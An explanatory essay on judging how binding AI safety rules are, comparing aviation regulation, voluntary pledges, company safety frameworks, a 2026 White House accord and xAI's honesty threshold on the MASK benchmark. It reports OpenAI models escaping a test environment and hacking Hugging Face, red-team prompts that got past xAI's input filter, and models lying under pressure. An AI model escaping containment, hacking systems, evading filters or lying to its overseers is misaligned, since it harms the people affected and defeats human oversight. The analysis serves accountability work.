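# How to tell binding AI safety rules from safety statements with no enforceable consequence

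## What makes an AI safety rule binding

AI safety rules are written statements in which governments and AI companies set out how they will limit the dangers of advanced AI systems, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Most of these statements are voluntary. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts guided, found that only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some risk management practices into legal requirements. Voluntary and legal documents both refer to thresholds, safeguards and assessments, so their wording is a poor guide to whether they are binding.

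Sentences in the same document often differ greatly in how binding they are, so it helps to classify each sentence rather than the whole document. A *principle*, such as "AI should benefit everyone", states what an organisation values without requiring anyone to take a specific action. A *commitment*, such as "We will test our models before release", states what an organisation says it will do, with no fixed consequence if it does not. A *constraint* forbids an action until a stated condition is met, and someone other than the actor can enforce it. "Nobody may release the model until the inspector has signed the test report" is a constraint, provided the inspector does not answer to the person who wants the release.

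To judge how binding a rule is, a reader needs to find four things. The *trigger* is the event or measurement that brings the rule into force. The *authority* is the person or body with the right to decide, veto or waive. The *consequence* is what follows a breach, such as a blocked release, a fine, a court order or a lost contract. The fourth is who may amend the rule, because a company that can rewrite a rule as soon as it works against the company's interests has committed to little.

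### A rule from aviation

Airlines have used minimum equipment lists since 1953, according to an older notice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. A minimum equipment list names the items that may be broken when an aircraft departs, and every other item that affects airworthiness must work. With some exceptions, the US regulation *Inoperative instruments and equipment* (eCFR) provides that "no person may take off an aircraft with inoperative instruments or equipment installed" without an approved list for that aircraft and the FAA's authorization to use it.

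The rule applies to any fault found before takeoff, which the FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), a guidance circular for airlines and other commercial operators, defines as the moment the pilot applies power. If an instrument fails while the aircraft is taxiing, the pilot must consult the dispatcher and the maintenance staff. If the item is not on the minimum equipment list, the aircraft returns to the gate for repair. If it is on the list, the operator may postpone the repair, subject to the list's conditions and a deadline, which for most items is 3, 10 or 120 days, not counting the day the fault was found.

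An FAA inspector approves the list and must approve each amendment before it takes effect. The operator's list must be at least as strict as the FAA's master list for that type of aircraft. The operator, the pilot and the dispatcher all answer for each flight. An aircraft that flies outside the list is not airworthy, which makes the flight a violation, and an operator that fails to keep its list up to date can lose the authorization.

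The FAA also requires specific wording, for a reason that applies to AI rules too. For distance measuring equipment, a radio navigation aid, the master list uses the general phrase "As required by 14 CFR", meaning the aviation regulations, but an operator may not copy that phrase into its own list. An acceptable entry lets the equipment be out of order "provided flight remains below FL 240", roughly 24,000 feet. A pilot can check the altitude immediately, but with the general phrase would have to work out what the regulations require.

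The system still leaves room for judgement. For some smaller aircraft with no approved list, a pilot or mechanic may decide that a broken item is not a hazard, but only if the item falls outside several categories listed in the eCFR. An operator can also ask for a special flight permit. A constraint can leave people choices and still bind them, so long as someone else sets the limits. The circular runs to eleven chapters, but the FAA states on its first page that it does not have the force of law, which comes from the much shorter regulation behind it.

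### Principles and joint pledges

Statements of ethics principles are the least binding documents in AI policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed their "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024, Australian Government copy). That statement would be hard to breach because it doesn't require anyone to do anything.

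Joint pledges by companies go further. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies in July 2023. At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai. ("Frontier" models are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence.) Chinese companies have also made their own pledges. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one from December 2024, in which seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, promised to assess the safety of models before making them public.

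The most demanding promise in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, is in the fourth paragraph. In extreme cases, the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards would bring its risks under the thresholds. A promise to stop training or release when the required safeguards are missing is a *pause commitment*. On its face, it is about as strict as a company's promise can be.

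Its trigger is a *threshold*, a level of capability or risk that each company sets for itself. The companies should take input from their home governments, but only "as appropriate", which is a *discretion clause*, meaning wording that leaves the action to the actor's choice. The company is also the authority, since it may proceed if it judges that the remaining risk is below its threshold. The text sets no consequence for a breach. The companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided the companies publish the changes and their reasons. By the definitions above, this is a commitment, but everything in it except the central verb is fairly loose.

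The signatories also pledged to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on how a company tests its strongest models and what it does when one reaches a threshold. The December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with a published framework. Ten of them are original Seoul signatories. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai also signed at Seoul but are not on the list. The pledge sets no penalty for signatories that do not publish a framework.

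Most supporters of the Seoul pledge did not claim that it was binding. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected it to speed up shared standards and help the public judge whether a given company does enough. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, thought it would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed it but added that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Hendrycks's expectation has held up reasonably well, because California now requires large developers by statute to publish and follow a safety framework. That obligation comes from the statute, however, and the pledge itself is still not binding.

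### How a safety framework works

The twelve frameworks on METR's list come from Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They differ a good deal, but most follow the same sequence.

The developer begins with a threat model, a plausible route from something a model can do to a catastrophe, and sets a threshold along that route. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, over and above what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. The sequence from there is:

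1. Evaluate the model, usually before deployment and often during training and after release as well. Testers have to try to draw out everything the model can do, because a lazy test leaves a dangerous model under the threshold on paper.
2. Compare the result with the threshold.
3. If the model has reached the threshold, apply the matching safeguards. One group protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft. Another limits what users can get out of the model.
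4. Proceed if the safeguards are good enough, and hold if they are not.

This is usually called an *if-then commitment*: if a model can do a certain thing, certain protections will be in place before the developer continues. The fourth step is a *gate*, a point in development or release that nobody may pass until a named authority finds that the condition holds. At OpenAI's "High" threshold, the gate comes before deployment. At the next threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

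METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. It found neither in Cohere's. A framework without such conditions can still be useful as a description of how a company works, but nothing in it requires the company to stop a release.

There is some evidence that the sequence operates in practice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all applied stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The companies read their tests cautiously and acted without waiting for proof of danger.

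In ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, a news report on the Seoul pledge, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that evaluations are "meaningless" unless someone has the power to block a release. They compared AI with pharmaceuticals, where the regulator has the final say on whether a product goes on sale. "Meaningless" seems too strong if three of the leading developers added protections in the 2025 case because of their own evaluations. But the researchers are right that the weak point is who makes the decision. OpenAI's rule, like the aviation rule, forbids deployment until a condition holds, but OpenAI itself judges whether it holds. The developers in the 2025 case ran the tests, interpreted them and chose the remedy, and the public knows about the remedy largely because the developers reported it.

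### Strict rules and binding rules

How much a rule forbids is separate from how hard it is to escape. The Seoul paragraph is severe but binds nobody. The aviation list is fully binding, yet it is rather lenient because its purpose is to let aircraft fly with broken parts. For example, an airliner may leave without working de-icing equipment if it will not meet icing conditions.

Contracts and statutes are the documents most likely to bind. The other party to a contract can enforce it in court or by taking its business elsewhere. The state can enforce a statute, but a statute can require very little of a company. Under California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, a large developer "shall write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which must describe the thresholds that the developer itself uses. The law therefore makes the company's promise enforceable but no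 stricter. A company that writes a weak framework has little to comply with, and one that is worried about legal risk may have a reason to promise less than it used to. However, published frameworks are easy to compare, and a conspicuously weak one could embarrass the company.

A statute can also be strict about one danger and barely address another. China's Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of generative AI services that could sway public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues explain that to pass, a provider must show, among other things, that its model upholds core socialist values and avoids discrimination. They judge that Chinese rules so far aim mainly at content harms and security, and less at catastrophic risks. The assessment is enforceable, but it mostly tests for things other than biological weapons risk.

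A document labelled "voluntary" can still be tied to binding duties. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues point out that companies may use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, and that companies that don't sign it must show this another way.

A constraint does not have to be a law. A company might keep the weights of an unreleased model on a system that will not copy them until two members of the security team approve. An engineer who wants to ship the model early cannot do so without that approval, whatever the company's published principles. The request to copy is the trigger, the security team is the authority, and the consequence is that the weights are not copied. METR found protection for weights in eleven of the twelve frameworks, but it remains a commitment while it exists only as a sentence in a framework.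 It constrains the engineer once someone has built the control and given other people the power to approve requests. Whether it also constrains the company depends on who can amend it. It does not if the chief executive can have the permissions changed the same afternoon.

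## Reading the wording: who must do what, and by when

To classify a sentence in a safety document, it helps to take the sentence apart. Give each sentence a row in a table with seven columns, copy the document's own words into them, and leave a column blank if the sentence has nothing for it. A sentence with two verbs needs two rows, because a firm first half can make a soft second half look firm. Each blank costs the reader something different:

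1. The actor is whoever has to do the thing. "Models should be tested before release" names nobody, so the developer, its customers and the government can each suppose that the job belongs to someone else.
2. The verb decides whether a breach is possible at all. A company can break a "shall", a "must" or a "will". It can't really break an "aims to" or a "believes".
3. The action should be something that two people who disagree about the company could still agree had or hadn't happened. "Publish the test results" passes, and "promote a culture of safety" probably doesn't.
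4. The condition fixes when the duty applies. If it is missing from a duty that is meant for special circumstances, the company can always reply that those circumstances have not arisen.
5. Without a deadline, a promise is never late.
6. The evidence is what the actor must show, and to whom. If there is none, the reader has only the company's word.
7. An exception looks like a weakness, but a written exception has limits. A company with no written exceptions may still make some when it needs them, and then nobody outside knows where they stop.

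The American aviation rule on broken equipment is well worded by this test. The actor is "no person", the action is taking off, the condition is a broken item, and the evidence is an approved list together with the regulator's authorization. The exceptions are in writing. The rule has no deadline, but it doesn't need one because the prohibition applies at every takeoff. Searching a document for strong words is a poor substitute for reading it, since this rule's operative word is "may", which usually signals a free choice but is part of a ban in "no person may".

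### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". (Trump wants federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence.) The accord followed months of alarming incidents. In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other."

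The table below codes the accord's four layers of control and two later sentences, based on the wording in Tom's Hardware, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) and Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The table omits the actor and exception columns because the actor is always the company and no row has an exception.

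| Part of the accord | Verb | Action | Condition or time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | "we believe each company should" | Implement "robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to keep them from hacking | "during training and deployment" | Reports to the board committee |
| Second layer | The same | Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that problems get fixed | None | Reports to the board committee |
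| Third layer | The same | Partner with an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | None | Reports to the board committee |
| Fourth layer | The same | Designate an independent board committee to oversee all this, receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed | None | None |
| Meetings | "will" | Meet to establish standards and best practices | "regularly" | None |
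| Closing sentence | "are committed to" | Implement the controls and audits | None | None |

In the published quotations, which may miss a line or two, "believe" occurs three times, "should" once, and "will" once, in reference to the meetings. The article in Homeland Security Newswire, whose author worked on security agreements for the US government, says any government lawyer would immediately strike "believe" and "should" from such an agreement because they are unfalsifiable. That seems right, since nobody could prove that Meta does not believe in audits, and a company that skips something it "should" do has not broken a promise.

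However, the count makes the accord look slightly weaker than it is. The closing sentence includes the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this", where "this" refers to implementing the controls and audits. That wording turns the four layers from a principle into a commitment, even though the sentence contains no "will" or "shall". If one of the six companies still has no outside auditor and no such board committee in two years, a critic could fairly accuse it of breaking its word. It would be harder to show that a company had broken its commitment to the first layer, because the company could insist that its controls were "robust" and the accord doesn't define the word.

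The first layer also commits the company to having controls intended to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This looks like the strongest promise in the text, but because the quoted phrase follows the words "controls to", a model that hacks somebody does not necessarily breach it. The company can point to its controls and say that it did what it promised.

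No line has a date, and the closest wording is "promptly" and "regularly". Trump did set a deadline that day in his executive order on the new terminology, which calls for a proposed federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, according to Kumari in *US AI accord*.

Coding the original words is important because news reports tend to make them sound more binding. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) changed "should" to "must" and "mandates". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also wrote that the companies "must" implement the controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* instead weakened the hacking clause by misquoting "unintended" as "intended", which would commit the companies to preventing only the hacking they intended.

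### The test for foreign-investment agreements

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. It can let a deal go ahead on conditions that the companies accept in a written agreement. According to the article in Homeland Security Newswire, the law requires such an agreement to be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. The author suggests judging the accord by the same criteria.

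An agreement is effective if keeping it would reduce the danger. The four layers might well do so, since an outside auditor could find a fault that the company's own staff had missed or preferred not to see. But if the auditor reports that the controls on a new model don't work, the board committee should make sure that somebody fixes them, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to hold the release in the meantime. The Newswire author adds that the accord doesn't change the companies' commercial incentives to keep testing frontier capabilities.

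Whether outsiders could verify compliance depends on the layer. They can find out fairly easily whether a company has a board committee or has hired an auditor, but it is harder to find out what the auditor examined. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the signatories did not set technical standards for what an auditor must test or say who the auditors would be. A company could hire a lenient firm, ask it an easy question and truthfully report that it had passed an independent assessment. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, November 2026), an auditor argued that the accord needs rules for auditors too, partly so that those who do the work properly aren't undercut by those who don't. Auditors have an interest in such rules, but the worry seems sound, since a company that picks and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

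Monitoring means that somebody keeps checking after the signing, and the signatories did not assign that job to a federal agency. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work. None of the four layers gives one company a right to inspect another.

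The accord is weakest on enforcement because it has no penalties. Duball reports that Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but those agencies could already pursue crimes before the accord. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

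The comparison with CFIUS is a little unfair to the accord's drafters. A company accepts strict terms from CFIUS because the government can otherwise block its deal. The six signatories had no pending deal that the White House could block, so they had much less reason to accept a "shall". This doesn't make the accord any more binding, but it suggests that better drafting alone would not have been enough.

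### One line rewritten as a gate

The third layer asks companies to partner with an independent auditor. A version that worked as a gate might read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> A company may not give outsiders access to a new frontier model until an auditor licensed by the federal agency has certified that the model's controls work. The auditor must base its decision on its own tests, send the results to the agency, and decide within 45 days of receiving the model. A company that breaks this rule must withdraw the model within 24 hours and pay 1% of its annual revenue. Only the agency may amend the rule, after 60 days' public notice, and no amendment applies to a model already under audit.

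The trigger is outside access to a new model. The auditor is the authority, and the test results are the evidence. The deadline applies to the auditor so that it can't block a model by doing nothing. The last two sentences state the consequence and the amendment rule. The draft still needs definitions of "frontier model" and "work", and an agency to write them.

The most obvious burden on signatories is delay. A company that releases four new models a year could spend up to 180 days a year waiting for certificates, although it could use some of that time for other preparations. It would also lose its free choice of auditor. The main purpose of the amendment clause is to stop a company from relaxing the rule when a competitor moves ahead, and companies would probably resist this part most.

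The gate could also make some things less safe. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model that is already on sale, the fix may count as a new model, leaving the flaw in place for 45 days. The rule therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes that only add restrictions. The gate also covers less than the line it replaces, because the accord's controls apply during training, whereas the gate applies when a model leaves the company. Some of the OpenAI models in the Hugging Face hack were unreleased, so the gate would have come too late for them. Catching that kind of incident would take a second gate before risky tests, with an outside auditor in the middle of the development process.

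The six companies could not adopt the whole rule by themselves, because they have no power to license auditors or impose fines. Licensing and fines would require legislation, and Duball reports that Trump opposes it and Congress cannot agree on it. The companies could adopt part of the rule by contract, if each gave its auditor a right to refuse a release and agreed to pay damages for ignoring a refusal.

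### The case for loose wording

The Cato Institute defends the accord largely because it is flexible. AI capabilities change quickly, and rules a government writes in advance can be too prescriptive and hold back innovation. Under the accord, companies choose their own auditor and avoid the usual problems of government licensing, while the auditor can still find flaws before anyone gets hurt. Cato also thinks a public promise gives the government some power to enforce it, since the Federal Trade Commission might act against a company that breaks it. National Law Review similarly argues that a framework prescribing every technical safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

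This is a good argument for leaving the technical methods open. A 2023 law that listed the exact tests for a dangerous model would be a poor guide to the models of 2026. But the argument is weaker for leaving out who decides, by what date, and what happens after a failure, because those things don't go out of date when a new model appears. The draft gate above names no tests, so the auditor could change its methods every month and the company would still need a certificate.

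Licensing is more difficult because a licensing agency can be slow and can end up protecting the auditors that already have licences. Someone who gives those risks a lot of weight could reasonably prefer to let companies choose any auditor and accept that some will choose badly.

Cato's own open questions also support more precise wording. Cato asks which agency or document would determine whether controls are "robust", and whether a good audit means that the government will leave a company alone. It worries that the executive could impose sanctions with little need to justify them. So vague terms may endanger companies as well, if an unfriendly administration gets to decide what they mean.

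The accord can also be defended on political grounds, since six competitors signed it and stricter wording might have drawn fewer signatures. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it to reporters as a start, and the text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If that happens, the four layers could serve as a first draft. But "may make sense" commits nobody to supporting such a law, and the leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting without signing even this version.

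### Firm wording that requires little

A reader can also make the opposite mistake and treat a sentence as more binding than it is because its verb is firm. The accord uses "will" only once, to say that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". A company can keep that promise by sending someone to the meetings, even if they produce no standards. A reader can avoid this mistake by asking what would count as breaking the promise. If only a complete refusal to take part would, the sentence requires almost nothing.

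A discretion clause can cancel a duty even when the sentence says "shall". "The company shall delay release as appropriate" requires nothing new of the company, since the company decides what is appropriate. But "as appropriate" has this effect only when it applies to the duty itself rather than to a detail of it. "The company shall notify the regulator within 24 hours, by telephone or email as appropriate" still requires notice within 24 hours, because the company chooses only the method.

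Definitions are the easiest to miss, because they often appear pages away from the duty. If a company promises an outside audit before every "release", but defines a release as making a model available to the general public, it could supply the model to a hundred large customers for a year without an audit and still keep its promise. The draft gate avoids this problem by referring to "anyone outside the company". The accord has a similar gap, because it refers to companies that are "training and deploying" frontier models. On a strict reading, that wording would exclude a company that trained such a model and only ever used it internally.

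The pending federal definition of "Super Intelligence" could affect which companies a future law binds. The definition will probably be broad, since the term is meant to replace "artificial intelligence". But if Congress attached audit duties to the term and defined it to cover only systems that outperform people at everything, a company could avoid even strictly worded duties by arguing that its models don't outperform people at some tasks.

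## Testing the trigger: what is measured, and who measures it

Even a firmly worded, carefully defined duty applies only when its trigger is met. If the trigger is that a model has become "dangerous", and the company decides what counts as dangerous, then the company also decides whether the duty applies. Many safety frameworks deal with this by tying the duty to a test result, so a reader has to examine the test as closely as the wording.

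*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the research group SaferAI, describes a usable trigger as a pair of measurements, each with its own threshold. A *risk indicator* measures how dangerous a model is, and a *safeguard indicator* (the study's term is "key control indicator") measures how well the protections work. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the protections must reach the safeguard threshold. If they can't, the company should stop developing or deploying the model until they can. The company should base both thresholds on a *risk tolerance*, the most harm it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. Without one, outsiders can't tell why the thresholds were set at those levels.

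Two figures from xAI, which makes the Grok models, show how a risk threshold and a safeguard threshold could work together, although xAI never joined them into one rule. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), an early version of its framework, lists 22.1% as the average score of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory skills. That score could be the risk threshold. The safeguard threshold could be the limit in xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of 20 August 2025, under which the system should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry.

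According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4.1 scored 61% on the text questions of the virology test with its safeguards removed, so it is far past the risk threshold. xAI's input filter, which should catch restricted questions before the model answers them, missed 3% of those on biology and almost none on chemistry, which is within the limit. But when the testers added wording meant to get past the filter, it missed 20% on biology and 12% on chemistry. The model may refuse some of the questions that the filter misses, so the share it answers could be lower. Even so, whether Grok 4.1 passes could depend on whether the test includes users who try to get past the filter, and xAI's rule doesn't specify that.

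The same questions apply to any trigger. Would two people with the same results agree on whether the model had reached the threshold? Which models does the rule cover, and does it include every mode of a model, later updates, and models used only inside the company? Who runs the test, and do outsiders see the results? How often does the company repeat it? How large is the safety margin? What happens if the result is inconclusive? People often argue about coverage, and critics have disputed whether triggers were met at OpenAI and Google.

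Repeat tests are necessary because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, new tools and methods of attack can make a model more dangerous even if nobody changes the model. A safety margin puts the threshold well below the dangerous level of capability, in case capabilities jump between two tests.

Companies often fail to specify what they will do if test results are inconclusive, although this may decide the hardest cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treated uncertainty as a reason for caution when they strengthened their safeguards in 2025. If a framework doesn't settle the matter in advance, the company will have to decide just before a launch, when it has the most to lose from a delay.

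### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. For each company and criterion, they published a score, the quotations behind it, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, treats them, and governs the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

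These scores are less bad than they look, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. The study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already promise. The median company could triple its score, to 54%, by adopting the best practice among its peers on every criterion.

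The gap was widest in governance, where the best-of-peers score was 75% and the median 20%. It was narrowest in risk analysis and evaluation, where the scores were 39% and 17%. One explanation in the paper is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks don't exist yet.

All twelve companies in the study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, so their standards could weaken together.

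Most companies also used discretion clauses such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards later rather than specify them in advance, which leaves a risk indicator with no definite safeguard attached to it. They did this especially for loss of control, where they typically described open research questions instead of protections. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified, and without that testing, a trigger can't fire for those dangers.

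Few frameworks gave anyone the job of challenging a convenient test result. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

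The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It scored documents rather than conduct, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. It checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and the scores involve judgement. Some are also out of date, because Anthropic and xAI have both issued new frameworks since the study. Anthropic's 34% is therefore not a measure of how safe the company is. But scoring the documents is a sensible way to find out how binding they are, since outsiders can only hold a company to what it has published.

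### xAI's honesty threshold

For about ten months, xAI's framework included a numerical condition for releasing a model. The February 2025 draft had only a placeholder for its virology threshold, "X% (e.g. 15%)". The August version set a deployment criterion of "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Each question concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester first gives the model a reason to misstate the fact, perhaps by asking for a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. The tester then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms to find out what the model believes. A second language model works out what each answer claims, and a program compares the claims. A statement made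 under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts a consistent belief. Evasive answers and answers from a model with no consistent belief don't count as lies.

The trigger is easy to measure, and anyone with access to a model can run the public questions. It is also lenient. Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models from before the rule, and only Grok 2 (63%) and DeepSeek-V3 (53.5%) were above 50%. xAI didn't explain what level of harm 50% was meant to prevent, so the rule has a threshold but no risk tolerance. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". That seems a little strong, because a model that lies readily is harder to supervise. But putting a false statistic in a press statement is very different from hiding its aims from its developers.

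The table shows the dishonesty rates (lower is better) that xAI published in its model cards, the reports that accompany its releases. The latest card in the table is xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from Microsoft's product page, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*.

| Model | Mode | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Standard | 43% | Yes |
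| Grok Code Fast 1 | Standard | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | With reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast | Without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 | Thinking | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 | Non-thinking | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | Single agent | 27%, on a modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | Multiple agents | Not reported | Unknown |

It is easy to get the direction of the measure wrong. Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time and passed, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives 49% as its "honesty rate". Since xAI calculates honesty as 100% minus the lying rate, that would mean the model lied 51% of the time and broke the rule.

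Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, did not pass. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) is dated six days after the framework. Gallagher reports that xAI justified the release by arguing that the threshold didn't apply to a coding model. In the model card, xAI made a slightly different argument and didn't mention the threshold. It wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns", since it had built the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

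This is a weak reading of the rule. The criterion applied to "system deployment", with no exemption for coding models, and xAI noted in the same model card that people could use Grok Code Fast 1 for general chat. xAI's view of the risk has some merit, however. The company ran MASK without the software tools the model normally uses, so the 71.9% doesn't show how often the model would lie to a programmer about code. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that carry out tasks on their own. If both points are right, coding models needed a more suitable honesty test, and xAI had not set one.

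xAI also had a way out in its own text. In a later part of the August framework, it wrote that for a particular "type of release" the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". It didn't cite this passage in the model card, but the passage makes the 50% rule much less binding than it looks. The threshold was a number that anyone could check, and xAI could still decide that a failing score didn't matter.

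xAI tested Grok 4.20's single-agent mode on MASK but not its multi-agent mode, because MASK has to override instructions that those agents need. xAI's new framework of December 2025 had kept the 50% rule without stating what should happen if the company couldn't run the test (xAI, 2025). The model was already public when xAI published the model card. The single-agent result of 27% is also hard to compare with earlier scores, because it comes from a modified version of MASK.

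xAI ran these tests itself, and some of its published results have needed correction. In the Grok 4.1 card, it disclosed that earlier tests of whether its models refuse harmful requests had mistakenly used only the English prompts. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published under xAI's current trading name, SpaceXAI, lists a correction to its MASK results dated five days after the card. xAI deserves credit for disclosing the errors, but a correction made after a release comes too late to affect the decision to release, which is a good reason to have someone else check the results first. xAI did give outside evaluators an early version of Grok 4.20 to audit for deception, but it didn't report their findings in the card.

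### A score one point below the threshold

Grok 4.1 Thinking passed by a single percentage point, and a margin that small could easily be luck. xAI gives the number of MASK questions as 1,000. (Ren and colleagues hold back another 500.) A score on 1,000 questions is an estimate of how often the model would lie across all the similar questions that somebody could have asked. The usual measure of how far such an estimate may be off is the standard error:

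√(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly 46% to 52%, so the threshold is well inside it. If the model's true lying rate were exactly 50%, it would still score 49% or lower on about 27% of such tests. A model with a true rate of 52% would pass about one time in ten. For Grok Code Fast 1, the interval on the same number of questions runs from about 69% to 75%, entirely above the threshold.

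A safety margin would deal with this. xAI could have required a score low enough that a model with a true rate of 50% would reach it by chance no more than 5% of the time. With 1,000 questions, the pass mark would be about 47%. Grok 4 and the non-thinking mode of Grok 4.1 would have passed, but Grok 4.1 Thinking would not. Alternatively, xAI could have used a longer test, though a score of 49% would have counted as reliably below 50% only with about 6,800 questions.

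This calculation probably understates the uncertainty. It treats the questions as a random sample, but people wrote the pressure prompts by hand to cover particular kinds of lie. It also assumes the automatic grader makes no mistakes. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automated result 86.4% of the time. If xAI's grader was about as accurate, it got roughly 136 of the 1,000 verdicts wrong. Many of those errors would cancel out, because the grader would count some honest answers as lies and some lies as honest answers. But if it missed ten more lies than it falsely reported, the true total would be 500 instead of 490, and the model would have failed.

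Grok 4.1 Thinking scored below the threshold, which xAI set without a margin, so none of this shows that the model broke the rule. But the result is weak evidence that the model lies less than half the time under pressure, which is what the rule was supposed to establish.

### Whether precise thresholds come too early

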